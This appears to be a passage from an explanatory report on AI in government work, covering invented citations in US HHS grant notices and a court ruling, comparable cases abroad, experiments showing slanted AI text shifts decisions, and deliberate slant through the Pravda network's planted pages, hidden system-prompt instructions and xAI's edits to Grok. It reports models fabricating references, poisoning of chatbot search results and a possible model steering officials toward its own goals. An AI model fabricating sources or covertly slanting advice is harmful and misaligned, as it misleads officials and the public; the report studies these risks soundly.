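An invented citation is a reference to a work that does not exist. Language models can produce one easily because references follow a fixed pattern. For example, a model trained on many papers about contraception can combine a likely author, title and journal without having found such an article. Invented citations in a government document suggest that nobody opened the sources before publication. In 2026, invented citations became evidence in a US court case about sex education.

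### The teen pregnancy notices

Congress created the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program in 2009 and gave it $101 million for 2026. About three quarters of the grant money pays for repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, and the rest pays for testing new ones. For most of the programme's history, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reviewed the evidence to identify the proven programmes, much as the clearinghouse for foster-care services does.

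On 23 June 2026 HHS published two notices inviting applications for new grants. The notice for proven programmes did not mention this review. Recipients would have to teach "sexual risk avoidance", which means abstinence, and "body literacy", which the notices defined as understanding how a healthy body works. Education Week (2026) reported that programmes that stressed marriage before having children would get priority. According to Hennepin County's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion* (2026), the notices claimed that girls who learn body literacy "are much more likely to remain abstinent" than other girls. On 26 June HHS ended nearly all the existing grants, which had two years left.

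Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington state, a regional branch of Planned Parenthood, and SIECUS, a group that promotes sex education, sued HHS on 14 July.

### What checking the seven references showed

The footnotes of the two notices cited seven works. A sworn statement in Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes how a legal assistant for the plaintiffs' lawyers began searching for them on 4 July. A Google search for each author, title and journal produced exact matches for only two. For the other five, the assistant checked the journal issue or publisher's website named in the footnote, then research databases and the authors' own publication lists.

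| Work cited in the notices | What the search found |
|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues (2012), on causes of unintended pregnancy | No such article in the journal issue or on Hall's CV |
| Klaus (2004), on abstinence and fertility awareness among teenagers | No such work on the named publisher's website |
| Polis and Zabin (2012), on fertility knowledge and pregnancy risk | A similar title by the same authors in another journal |
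| Manhart and colleagues (2011), on overlapping sexual relationships among adolescents | A similar title in another journal, about people aged 18 to 39 |
| Sinai and colleagues (2012), on fertility-awareness methods of family planning | A similar title in another journal |
| O'Donnell (2009), on the definition of health promotion | Found as cited |
| Hebert-Beirne and colleagues (2017), on teaching pelvic health in schools | Found as cited |

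The details make an ordinary typing error unlikely. HHS gave the page numbers of the Hall article as 1 to 8, but the printed articles in that issue start at page 388. The real title of the Manhart article ends with "Among Urban 18-39-Year-Olds", but in the notices it ends with "Among Adolescents". The change made a study of adults look relevant to a programme for teenagers. A hurried checker who saw the nearly identical title in a search result might have accepted the citation.

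The assistant worked for one side in the case, but anyone can repeat the search. The plaintiffs' next argument, that the three misquoted articles would not have supported HHS even with correct references, requires more judgement. They gave reasons for two. The Manhart article is about adults, and the Sinai article reviews how well certain family-planning methods work, not whether lessons lead girls to abstain. The brief gives no such reason for the article by Polis and Zabin.

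The two correct references do not obviously support the claim about abstinence either. One is about what health promotion means, and the other, judging by its title, measured what girls knew after a course. HHS may have cited them for other points.

### The duty to give supported reasons

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US court can set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary and capricious". Judge Christopher Cooper's ruling of 19 August, *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), explains that an agency fails this test if it relies on factors Congress did not intend, ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. It also fails if its explanation is too implausible to be put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

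A judge may not reject an agency's policy just because he or she prefers a different one. HHS could change its approach to teen pregnancy, as new administrations often do, but it had to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it.

Courts consider only the reasons an agency gave when it acted. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said that not all teaching under the grants had to address abstinence or body literacy. Cooper wrote in the opinion that this might be sensible, but that it came from the lawyer and contradicted the notices. By the same logic, an agency cannot make up for an invented reference by having its lawyers find a real study later. It can withdraw the document and issue a new one with better evidence.

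The duty to give reasons applies earlier than most rules on AI decisions. HHS argued that the court could not yet review the notices because HHS had not chosen any recipients. Cooper disagreed because the criteria already excluded some applicants and had begun to change what applicants proposed. King County had been studying a programme for young men who were already sexually active, but under the new criteria it applied to run an abstinence programme for people who were not. The duty does not depend on who or what drafted the reasons, so it would also cover a transport rule written with Gemini.

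A court can enforce this duty only if someone with a stake in the outcome sues and the agency's action has legal consequences, which an internal briefing seldom does. The statute must also contain a standard the court can apply. Congress had said that most of this money must go to programmes with proven results. If it had given HHS a lump sum to spend as it liked, Cooper might have had no standard for judging the notices.

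### How much of the ruling depended on the citations

Cooper's 61-page opinion discussed the citations in one sentence and a supporting quotation from the plaintiffs' sworn statement. He wrote that the notices "(remarkably)" cited studies that appeared not to exist or not to support the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

Cooper inferred that HHS had used AI but did not establish it. He cited no admission, draft or record of a chatbot's output. The plaintiffs had argued only that AI use was "reasonable to infer". A careless person copying from a bad bibliography could also have put real articles in the wrong journals, though that is a less convincing explanation for the two works the assistant could not find at all.

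Most of the ruling rested on other problems:

- **Vague terms.** HHS barred programmes that "normalize" sexual activity among minors but did not define the word. Hennepin County could only guess why it had lost its grant.
- **Missing evidence.** The notices did not address evidence that teaching only abstinence is ineffective. HHS itself acknowledged a "near absence" of national standards for body literacy education, so there seemed to be no proven programme to repeat.
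- **The wrong budget.** Congress had set aside a separate $35 million for abstinence education, which suggested that it did not want this program to teach only that.
- **Unexplained changes.** HHS cut the length of some grants from five years to two and gave extra points to applicants who had never held one, without explaining why.

Cooper also doubted that anyone could run a programme to prevent teen pregnancy without discussing sex. HHS would have faced all these objections even if its seven references had been perfect, so the faulty citations probably did not decide the case, but they made it harder to believe that the department had studied the evidence before writing the policy.

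Some of this evidence came from interested parties. SIECUS, which campaigns for broader sex education, supplied the statement that abstinence-only teaching does not work. Cooper relied on it partly because the government had not rebutted it, and he noted that the answer might differ for some age groups or communities. Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs’ Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026) argues that HHS hardly defended the policy and instead promised that a later review of the full record would show sound reasoning.

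News reports made the citations seem more central than they were. HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* attributes the count of two invented studies to Cooper, but Cooper was quoting the plaintiffs' statement. The headline is also misleading because Cooper did not restore the grants that HHS had ended.

### What the court did not restore

Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) bars HHS from carrying out the new policy until the court makes a final ruling. HHS can still invite applications under the earlier criteria. The order does not reinstate the cancelled grants. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that there are dozens of them, worth about $67 million.

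Cooper's reasons concerned jurisdiction and irreparable harm, not the quality of the evidence. A different court, the Court of Federal Claims, hears most contract claims against the US government, and judges disagree about whether grants like these are contracts. Cooper thought the question was too close to justify ordering payments that the government might never recover. SIECUS had no grant agreement, so it could probably avoid this problem, but it had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm.

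The plaintiffs therefore won the chance to compete for new money but did not get their old funding back. King County had said that losing that funding would largely waste three years of research. The Planned Parenthood branch had already announced that it would lay off ten employees. Readers who find a bad reference a few days after publication may still be too late to prevent the harm.

The parties have since been disputing what happens to the money. Georgetown Law's list of filings shows that the plaintiffs asked the court on 2 September to hold the funds and that HHS responded nine days later. In October the county's lawyers alleged that the administration had illegally awarded money from the program to a contractor with links to President Trump, out of public view and with unusual haste (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention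 funds*). The August ruling is provisional, and Cooper warned that his conclusions "may not harden into settled judgments later".

### Four other government documents

HHS had faced a similar embarrassment a year earlier. In May 2025 a commission led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, which had 522 references. The news site NOTUS looked them up and contacted some of the supposed authors. One of them, the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, said she had not written the paper the report attributed to her. The Washington Post then found that some of the web addresses in the references contained a marker left by OpenAI's software.

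In July 2025 the Australian government published a report in which the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited one of his colleagues with a book he had never heard of. The report also misquoted a court judgment. Deloitte later disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it repaid part of its fee of about A$440,000.

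In August 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published the Education Accord, a ten-year plan for its schools. The broadcaster CBC reported that researchers could not find many of the sources the plan cited. One was a film that does not exist, and the same reference appears as a made-up example in a university's style guide.

In April 2026, South Africa published a draft national policy on AI. The news site News24 checked the policy's academic references with the journals they named, and editors confirmed that they had never published some of the articles.

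| Document | Bad references | Who found them | How | Time from publication | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Make America Healthy Again" report | At least 7 of 522 | NOTUS | Looked up works and asked authors | One week | References corrected; the government said the substance was the same |
| Deloitte's report for Australia | 14 of 141 removed | Chris Rudge | Recognised a false book title | Under two months | Partial refund; recommendations unchanged |
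| Newfoundland and Labrador's Education Accord | At least 15 | CBC and academics | Searched libraries and databases | About two weeks | The province promised corrections to the references |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | At least 6 of 67 | News24 | Looked up articles and asked journals | About two weeks | The minister withdrew the draft |

The evidence of AI use also differs between cases. Deloitte admitted using AI. The marker in the American report is strong evidence that someone used OpenAI's software for at least some references. The South African minister, Solly Malatsi, called unchecked AI citations the most plausible explanation. In the Canadian and Hennepin County cases, AI use is inferred from the errors.

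Only South Africa withdrew its policy. The American and Australian governments replaced the references and kept the conclusions. That may be reasonable if other evidence supports the conclusions. A review of a computer system, for example, depends largely on examining the system. But someone may also have reached the conclusions first and added the references afterwards, and a corrected reference list does not show whether that happened.

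### Why these errors came to light

Anyone with an internet connection can check whether a reference exists. Rudge needed only to know a colleague's work, and the plaintiffs' legal assistant needed no medical training. If each check takes five minutes, one person could look up all 522 references in the American report in about 44 hours. Journalists and political opponents have a good reason to check, because an invented study makes a simple and embarrassing story.

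Checking whether a study supports a claim takes longer than checking that the study exists, because someone has to read it. A real source can also be wrong, as in the glacier case. Checking whether a brief has left out other studies is harder still, because the reader needs to know what other studies exist.

Suppose that 20 equally precise studies have tested a sex education programme. Six found an effect of 0.30 on a common scale and 14 found none, so the average is:

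(6 × 0.30 + 14 × 0) ÷ 20 = 0.09

One brief cites all 20 and adds an invented study that also reports an effect of 0.30. Its average is:

(7 × 0.30 + 14 × 0) ÷ 21 = 0.10

A second brief cites only the six favourable studies, with every author, journal and page number correct. Its average is 0.30, more than three times the true figure. Someone who looks up the references will find problems only in the first brief, although the second is far more misleading. To discover the omitted studies, a reader would have to repeat the search or have a complete list of studies, like the FDA's list of antidepressant trials.

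The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how often AI misleads governments, because invented citations are the kind of error that outsiders can most easily find. If a model had given any of these governments a one-sided selection of real studies, NOTUS or News24 could have checked every reference without finding a problem.

The Hennepin County case is partly a counterexample, because Cooper did consider evidence that HHS had left out. But the plaintiffs included organisations that had worked in sex education for years and had just lost their funding. They knew what was missing, had lawyers and could rely on a statute that required proof. Few people have those advantages when a ministry publishes a strategy, and nobody outside government has them when an official briefs a minister privately.

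### Will better models solve the problem?

Older measurements partly support the view that invented references were a fault of weaker models. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder asked two versions of ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 were invented, compared with 18% from GPT-4. In a 2025 test of GPT-4o on mental health topics, Jake Linardon and colleagues found that 35 of 176 references (20%) were invented. The rate was 6% for depression but nearly 30% for body dysmorphic disorder, which fewer researchers have studied. A policy on an obscure subject such as body literacy may therefore have a higher risk of invented references.

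Those models are now old. Newer systems can search the web before they write and link to the pages they find, which makes them much less likely to invent a reference. Ordinary software can also compare each reference with a library database and flag those that do not match. Governments now have little excuse for publishing an invented reference, whichever model they use.

Even a very low error rate would not remove the problem from long documents. If one reference in 1,000 were invented, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a report with 522 references would be:

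1 − 0.999⁵²² ≈ 41%

The more serious problem is that a real reference may not support the sentence that cites it. Singha Roy and colleagues tested research systems that searched for their sources but seldom opened the documents they cited and often overstated the evidence. These systems are much newer than the models tested for invented references.

So the reply is largely right about invented references, but not about citations in general. Better models also remove a useful warning, because a reader who looks up an invented study learns within minutes that nobody checked the document properly. If a model cites only real studies, an official can publish its work with just as little checking, and readers won't be able to tell from the references.

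## Experiments on whether slanted AI text changes decisions

A one-sided selection of real studies can pass every check on its references. Researchers have tested whether slanted AI text changes decisions by giving people text that favours one side and comparing their choices with those of people who saw neutral text or none. Most participants were recruited online and paid. The experiments on officials mostly used predictions or recommendations, not written summaries.

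### Dividing a city's budget with a slanted model

In the experiment closest to policy work, *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States each played the mayor of a city. They divided leftover public money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, areas that liberals and conservatives tend to rank differently. They then sent the plan to a chatbot for comments, discussed it with the chatbot and submitted a final version.

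The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Fisher and colleagues used hidden instructions to give it a liberal slant for some participants and a conservative slant for others, and kept it neutral for a comparison group. They didn't tell participants about this until the end. The table shows how participants changed their plans after talking to a model slanted against their own politics, in percentage points of the budget (95% confidence intervals in brackets).

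| Area | Democrats, conservative model | Republicans, liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) |
| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veterans | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) |

The Democrats moved 8.4% of the budget out of education and welfare, which would be $4.2 million of a $50 million budget. Some of this shift may have come from having a second chance to think, because the table compares people's final plans with their own first plans. The comparison with the neutral model is a better test of the slant. Fisher and colleagues made 16 such comparisons, one for each combination of party, slant and budget area, and 12 were statistically significant.

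The slanted models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different aspects of the budget. The conservative model's replies focused on citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal model's on equity and vulnerable residents. Nearly half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion.

Fisher's participants could reject every comment the AI made, but many still moved money in the direction of its slant. British trade officials use AI in a similar way when they ask it to criticise their draft advice, and they too can reject every comment.

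In a second task, the same people discussed obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a type of marriage that is harder to end. Democrats who used the conservative model became more favourable to conservative causes than those who used the neutral one. On two causes that liberals usually support, however, the neutral model seemed to move supporters of both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal model had no further effect. A model without political instructions may therefore still influence its users.

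### Writing assistants that suggest opinions

Officials also use AI to help them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For about half of these people, the researchers instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good, and for the others, that it is bad.

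People who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue in any given sentence that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

The assistant shifted what people wrote by about 0.5 standard deviations, but shifted the opinions they reported in the survey by only about 0.2. In government the text may matter more than the writer's opinions, since a minister reads the official's brief and may never learn what the official thinks.

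Haste explains part of the result, as the assistant had the largest effect on people who finished in under 160 seconds. But people who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write five sentences, also wrote text that leaned towards the assistant's view. Few people let the assistant write for them. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

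Most users did not notice the slant. When the assistant contradicted users' opinions, 30% recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10% when it agreed with them. Officials are therefore likely to miss a slant towards policies they already support.

Four of the five researchers later joined a larger project led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the project's two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some wrote unaided, some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, and others read the AI's arguments as a list before they started.

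On a five-point scale, people who received the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote unaided. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list, so new information cannot fully explain the shift. Even the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggested words moved toward the AI's position, though this result is less certain because people who refuse every suggestion may differ from others in ways that affect their opinions.

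For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who received slanted suggestions from GPT-4 shifted towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the comparison group's opinions did not shift.

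Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the psychological cause. People may infer their opinions from what they have just written, or adjust them to avoid feeling inconsistent. The suggested arguments may also be the easiest ones to remember when they take the survey. The two projects' findings support each other, but the projects share so many researchers that they are not independent, and a separate team should repeat the work.

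### Accurate summaries that lean one way

A summary can influence opinions without containing a false statement. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans summaries of a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968 for better representation of ethnic minorities in university courses. Some read text from Wikipedia and others read accurate summaries by GPT-4o. Everyone then gave opinions on related subjects, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

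| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told to take a conservative view | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, told to take a liberal view | 3.67 |

The opinions of people who read GPT-4o's ordinary summaries differed from those of people who read Wikipedia by 0.14 standard deviations. If opinions on a policy follow a normal distribution and half of the Wikipedia readers support it, a shift of that size would raise support to about 56%. That could decide a close question but would leave most people's answers unchanged.

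Wikipedia is not perfectly neutral, so the experiment shows that two accurate texts had different effects but cannot show which was fairer. Shu and colleagues tested only two events, although GPT-4o tended to give a liberal framing to others they tried, without being asked to. Models' tendency to overstate scientific findings can also mislead readers without anyone intending it.

### When warnings helped

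In the second autocomplete experiment, the researchers warned some people before they wrote that the AI might be slanted, and told others about the slant immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in opinions.

Fisher and colleagues did not warn anyone, but 54% of the people who used a slanted model later correctly said it was biased. Their budgets and opinions seemed to shift about as much as everyone else's. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the bias, and the groups were small. People who said they knew more about AI showed some signs of being less affected, but only one of those results was clearly significant.

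Warnings did better in an experiment with a chatbot that openly argued. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 tried to change each person's mind over three rounds of conversation. Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-step scale from 0 to 4. When people first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party, it fell by 0.86:

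(1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 ≈ 28%

The strong warning reduced the effect by 28%, and a milder one about bias against the person's party reduced it by 23%. Both worked significantly better than a general message that AI can be biased and that companies try to correct it. People who read the strong warning wrote longer replies and argued more.

But the chatbot in this experiment was defending the consensus among economists, under instructions to remain truthful, and the warning made people more resistant to its correction. The warning also reduced their support for politicians using AI to look up information on policy. A ministry that put a similar label on every AI summary might make its officials more suspicious of good summaries as well as bad ones.

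*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found a clearer benefit in a mock medical task. Participants looked at pictures of tissue and decided whether a fictional disease was present, which depended only on whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI system advised them and repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. People followed its wrong advice less often when they had read that it was wrong 20% of the time than when they had read that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing.

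A general warning also helped, but in the third experiment, people who received both the warning and the AI's advice still made more mistakes than people who worked without AI.

The results may conflict because a warning works best when people can act on it. In the medical task, participants could look at the picture and count the cells. In the economics conversation, they knew which side the chatbot was supposed to favour and could argue back. Someone reading a policy brief usually cannot see the studies it leaves out, so a warning gives them reason to doubt the brief but doesn't help them find the error.

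### How officials respond to advice from a machine

Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice too readily, even when other information contradicts it. For example, a Consult reviewer might leave a wrong tick in place without thinking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence of automation bias in aviation and medical diagnosis, and notes that the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the screen's design and how accountable people are.

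Selective adherence means accepting advice when it fits one's existing views or stereotypes. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both problems in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

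People did not follow the algorithm's advice more readily than the expert's in any of the three experiments. In the second, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that faces negative stereotypes, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, who did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to investigate parents for childcare benefit fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

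These results ease the worry that officials trust machines blindly, but they only compare trust in one adviser with trust in another. If officials trust an AI system about as much as they trust an expert, a slanted AI summary could still influence them as much as a slanted expert would.

Dutch police officers did show a form of selective adherence. *‘Just like I thought’* gave them a realistic mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations did not affect their trust. This fits the finding that users of a writing assistant seldom notice a slant towards their own opinion. Officials may be better at catching poor advice when they disagree with it.

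*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 1,592 members of the public. The public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9% of trials, and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets' training may have helped them resist incorrect advice, but it did not seem to make them better at accepting correct advice.

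Studies of real decisions also show mixed results. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines a US child-protection hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, probably because they had other information about each family. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that US judges often depart from algorithms' advice but usually make worse decisions when they do.

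All these people could compare the prediction or recommendation they were judging with something else, such as a case file or their own experience. An official who asks AI to summarise 200 unfamiliar studies has much less to compare the summary with. Researchers should therefore test briefings separately before applying the low error rates of cadets and civil servants to them.

### Arguing, selecting and supplying words

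AI text can influence a decision by arguing with the reader, by selecting what the reader sees, or by supplying words that the reader adopts. Researchers have tested argument most directly with a chatbot that disputed people's economic beliefs, and the supply of words most directly with autocomplete tools. Fisher's budget experiment combined argument with selection, because its chatbot commented on people's plans but emphasised different aspects of them. The historical summaries come closest to testing selection alone, though they mainly varied emphasis and framing.

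The effect sizes do not show which route is strongest. Arguing produced the largest change, 1.20 points on a five-point scale, but DiGiuseppe and Robison had chosen people because they held a particular belief, and some would probably have given a more moderate answer the second time anyway. The experiments also differed in their subjects and session lengths. Only the first autocomplete experiment made a direct comparison, and it found that supplying words had more effect than showing people a list of arguments.

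A minister who reads a brief does not usually talk to the model that helped write it. The model's arguments and suggested wording therefore matter mainly for the official who drafts the brief. According to Fourie and colleagues, drafting is probably the policy task that current models do best. By the time the minister reads the brief, the official has already chosen which studies and options to include.

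For that reader, the selection of studies probably matters most, because it can mislead someone who reasons perfectly. A skilled reader can resist a weak argument or rewrite a loaded phrase, but can't assess a study that the summary leaves out. The minister in the invented parenting example had no automation bias, and better judgement would not have revealed the three missing studies.

None of these experiments removed relevant studies from a research brief and measured whether officials then made a different decision. The Brazilian experiment with mayors did measure real changes in policy, but people had chosen the research and the summary was accurate.

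A direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers could give officials two briefs in which every sentence was true, leave the unfavourable studies out of one, and ask for a funding decision. They could also give some officials the full list of studies to see whether those officials used it.

### Whether a ministry would shrink the effect or multiply it

The volunteers worked alone for a few minutes and had no responsibility for the outcome. No colleague checked their work, and no finance ministry looked for reasons to reject their spending plans. The researchers also used strong slants. Jakesch and colleagues chose an extreme version to find out what was possible, so a typical assistant might have less effect.

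The experiments used old models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4.1. Newer ones may argue more persuasively or give more balanced answers, and these experiments cannot show which change would matter more.

Some features of government should reduce the effect. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), people who expect to answer for a decision examine it more thoroughly and consider more information, which weakens automation bias. Officials may have to defend a brief to a sceptical minister, who may then have to defend it in parliament. A department that would lose money under a proposal also has a strong motive to look for evidence against it.

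Other features of officials' work could make the effect worse. Officials often work on complex questions with little time, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews earlier studies which found that both conditions may increase overreliance on automated advice. Officials also use AI repeatedly. In the perception experiments of *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy. When a biased AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and repeated contact with it made their own judgements more biased. Judging faces is very different from judging policy, but the result suggests that experience with a biased AI does not automatically protect people from its influence.

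*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a month-long field experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. The researchers randomly gave some patients access to a generative AI chatbot. Each effect on decisions was in the direction of the AI's advice. This influence persisted even though the patients saw doctors, who are trained and responsible for their care. In government, lobbyists or members of the public could similarly bring AI advice to officials who have never used the tool. However, patients have more say over their own treatment than most citizens have over a policy.

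Whether an institution corrects a slant also depends on how many of its people use the same model. Suppose that ten officials each recommend what share of a budget should go to prisons, and that their individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out when the officials average their recommendations, and the standard deviation falls to:

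10 ÷ √10 ≈ 3.2 points

If a slanted model pushes everyone who uses it 3 points in the same direction, the group's average moves by 0.6 points when two of the ten officials use it and by the full 3 points when all ten do. A 3-point shift is small compared with one official's ordinary errors, but it is about as large as the ordinary error in the group's average.

The second situation is plausible. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey in several countries, found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini dominate AI use in the public sector. Most of this use comes from individuals adopting the tools themselves, not from their organisations. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2026) found from 31 interviews in eight public administrations that civil servants often use commercial tools outside official channels.

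Departments that disagree about a policy would probably catch a slanted argument, because at least one of them would want to rebut it. They are less likely to catch an omission if they have all asked the same model for the evidence. If their staff use the model informally, the departments may not know that they all relied on it, and may mistake their matching briefs for independent confirmation.

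## Deliberate slant from planted sources, model makers and models

When several departments share a slanted model, the slant may be deliberate. Outsiders can publish material for models to find. The company that makes a model, or the state that regulates the company, can change how the model answers. In theory, a model could also steer officials towards goals of its own.

As of December 2026, there is no public record of planted sources, model makers or models deliberately slanting a government's brief or decision. Journalists and researchers have found slant from planted sources and from model makers in chatbots open to the public, and the US government later bought access to one of those chatbots. Nobody has observed a model itself deliberately slanting government work, though one AI company names this as a risk of its own models.

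### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Russian claims. The sites publish no original content and copy from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that the network has targeted more than 80 countries and regions, largely through machine translation. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the news site Nukta.

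Few people seem to read the network's sites. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, concluded that the network aims to change AI models' answers rather than persuade human readers (Meduza (2025) quotes its report). The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, had reached a similar view a month earlier. Both inferred this from how the sites look and behave, but operators paid by the number of articles might build similar sites.

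Planted pages can reach a model in two ways. A developer may collect them as training text, or a chatbot may find them when it searches the web to answer a question. The second way is quicker, and it works best on subjects that few other people have written about. Suppose that the network has put 20 copies of a false claim online, and that a chatbot reads ten relevant pages chosen at random. If 980 other pages cover the subject, the expected number of planted pages among the ten is:

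10 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2

If only five other pages cover it, the number is:

10 × 20 ÷ 25 = 8

Real search engines rank pages by quality, which should help, but they can't rank highly a reliable page that nobody has written.

DFRLab also found links to the network on Wikipedia and in posts on X. A claim looks more credible on Wikipedia than on the original site, much as the glyphosate review gained credibility with each citation.

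### How often chatbots repeat its claims

In the best-known measurement, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*). The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of their answers and gave no real answer in 18.22%, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously In Popular Chatbots*. They rejected the claims in the remaining answers, a little under half.

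Academic researchers who later questioned four chatbots got a much lower figure. About 5% of the answers repeated a false claim, and 8% referred to one of the network's sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. The researchers called their test preliminary and narrow. They thought the chatbots mostly drew on the network when little else was available on the subject.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the tests used different kinds of questions. NewsGuard presented each claim to the chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Two thirds of its questions therefore encouraged a bad answer. That is a fair test of whether a propagandist can use a chatbot, but an official who wants to know what happened will usually ask neutrally. NewsGuard did not publish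 results for each chatbot, so outsiders cannot see whether a few poor ones raised the average. It sells ratings of news sites to AI companies, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

The lower figure is probably the better guide for ordinary questions on well-covered subjects. Neither is much use for a question such as who controls a small port in a war zone, where the network may have published more than all other sources combined. Both tests also used chatbots from 2025, and developers have had time since then to block the sites.

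The risk to a government depends on which tools its officials use. The British trade department's prototype for quick research reviews searches an index of academic work, where these sites would not appear. A diplomat who asks a public chatbot lacks that protection. In May 2025 Australia's public broadcaster said that a Pravda Australia site was trying to "poison" chatbots before the federal election, according to a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025). The broadcaster was reporting an attempt, and no published study appears to have traced a planted claim from a chatbot to a ministerial brief.

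### How xAI changed Grok's answers

A company can slant its model by editing the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that most chatbots receive before each conversation. By changing one sentence in it, the company can change millions of answers within minutes, without planting anything on the web. Fisher and colleagues slanted their chatbot this way in the budget experiment.

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which Elon Musk founded. In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and began publishing its prompts online.

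In July, after Musk had complained that Grok's answers were too left-wing, xAI officially instructed it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported, and to assume that opinions in the media were biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a separate update that had made Grok imitate users' posts.

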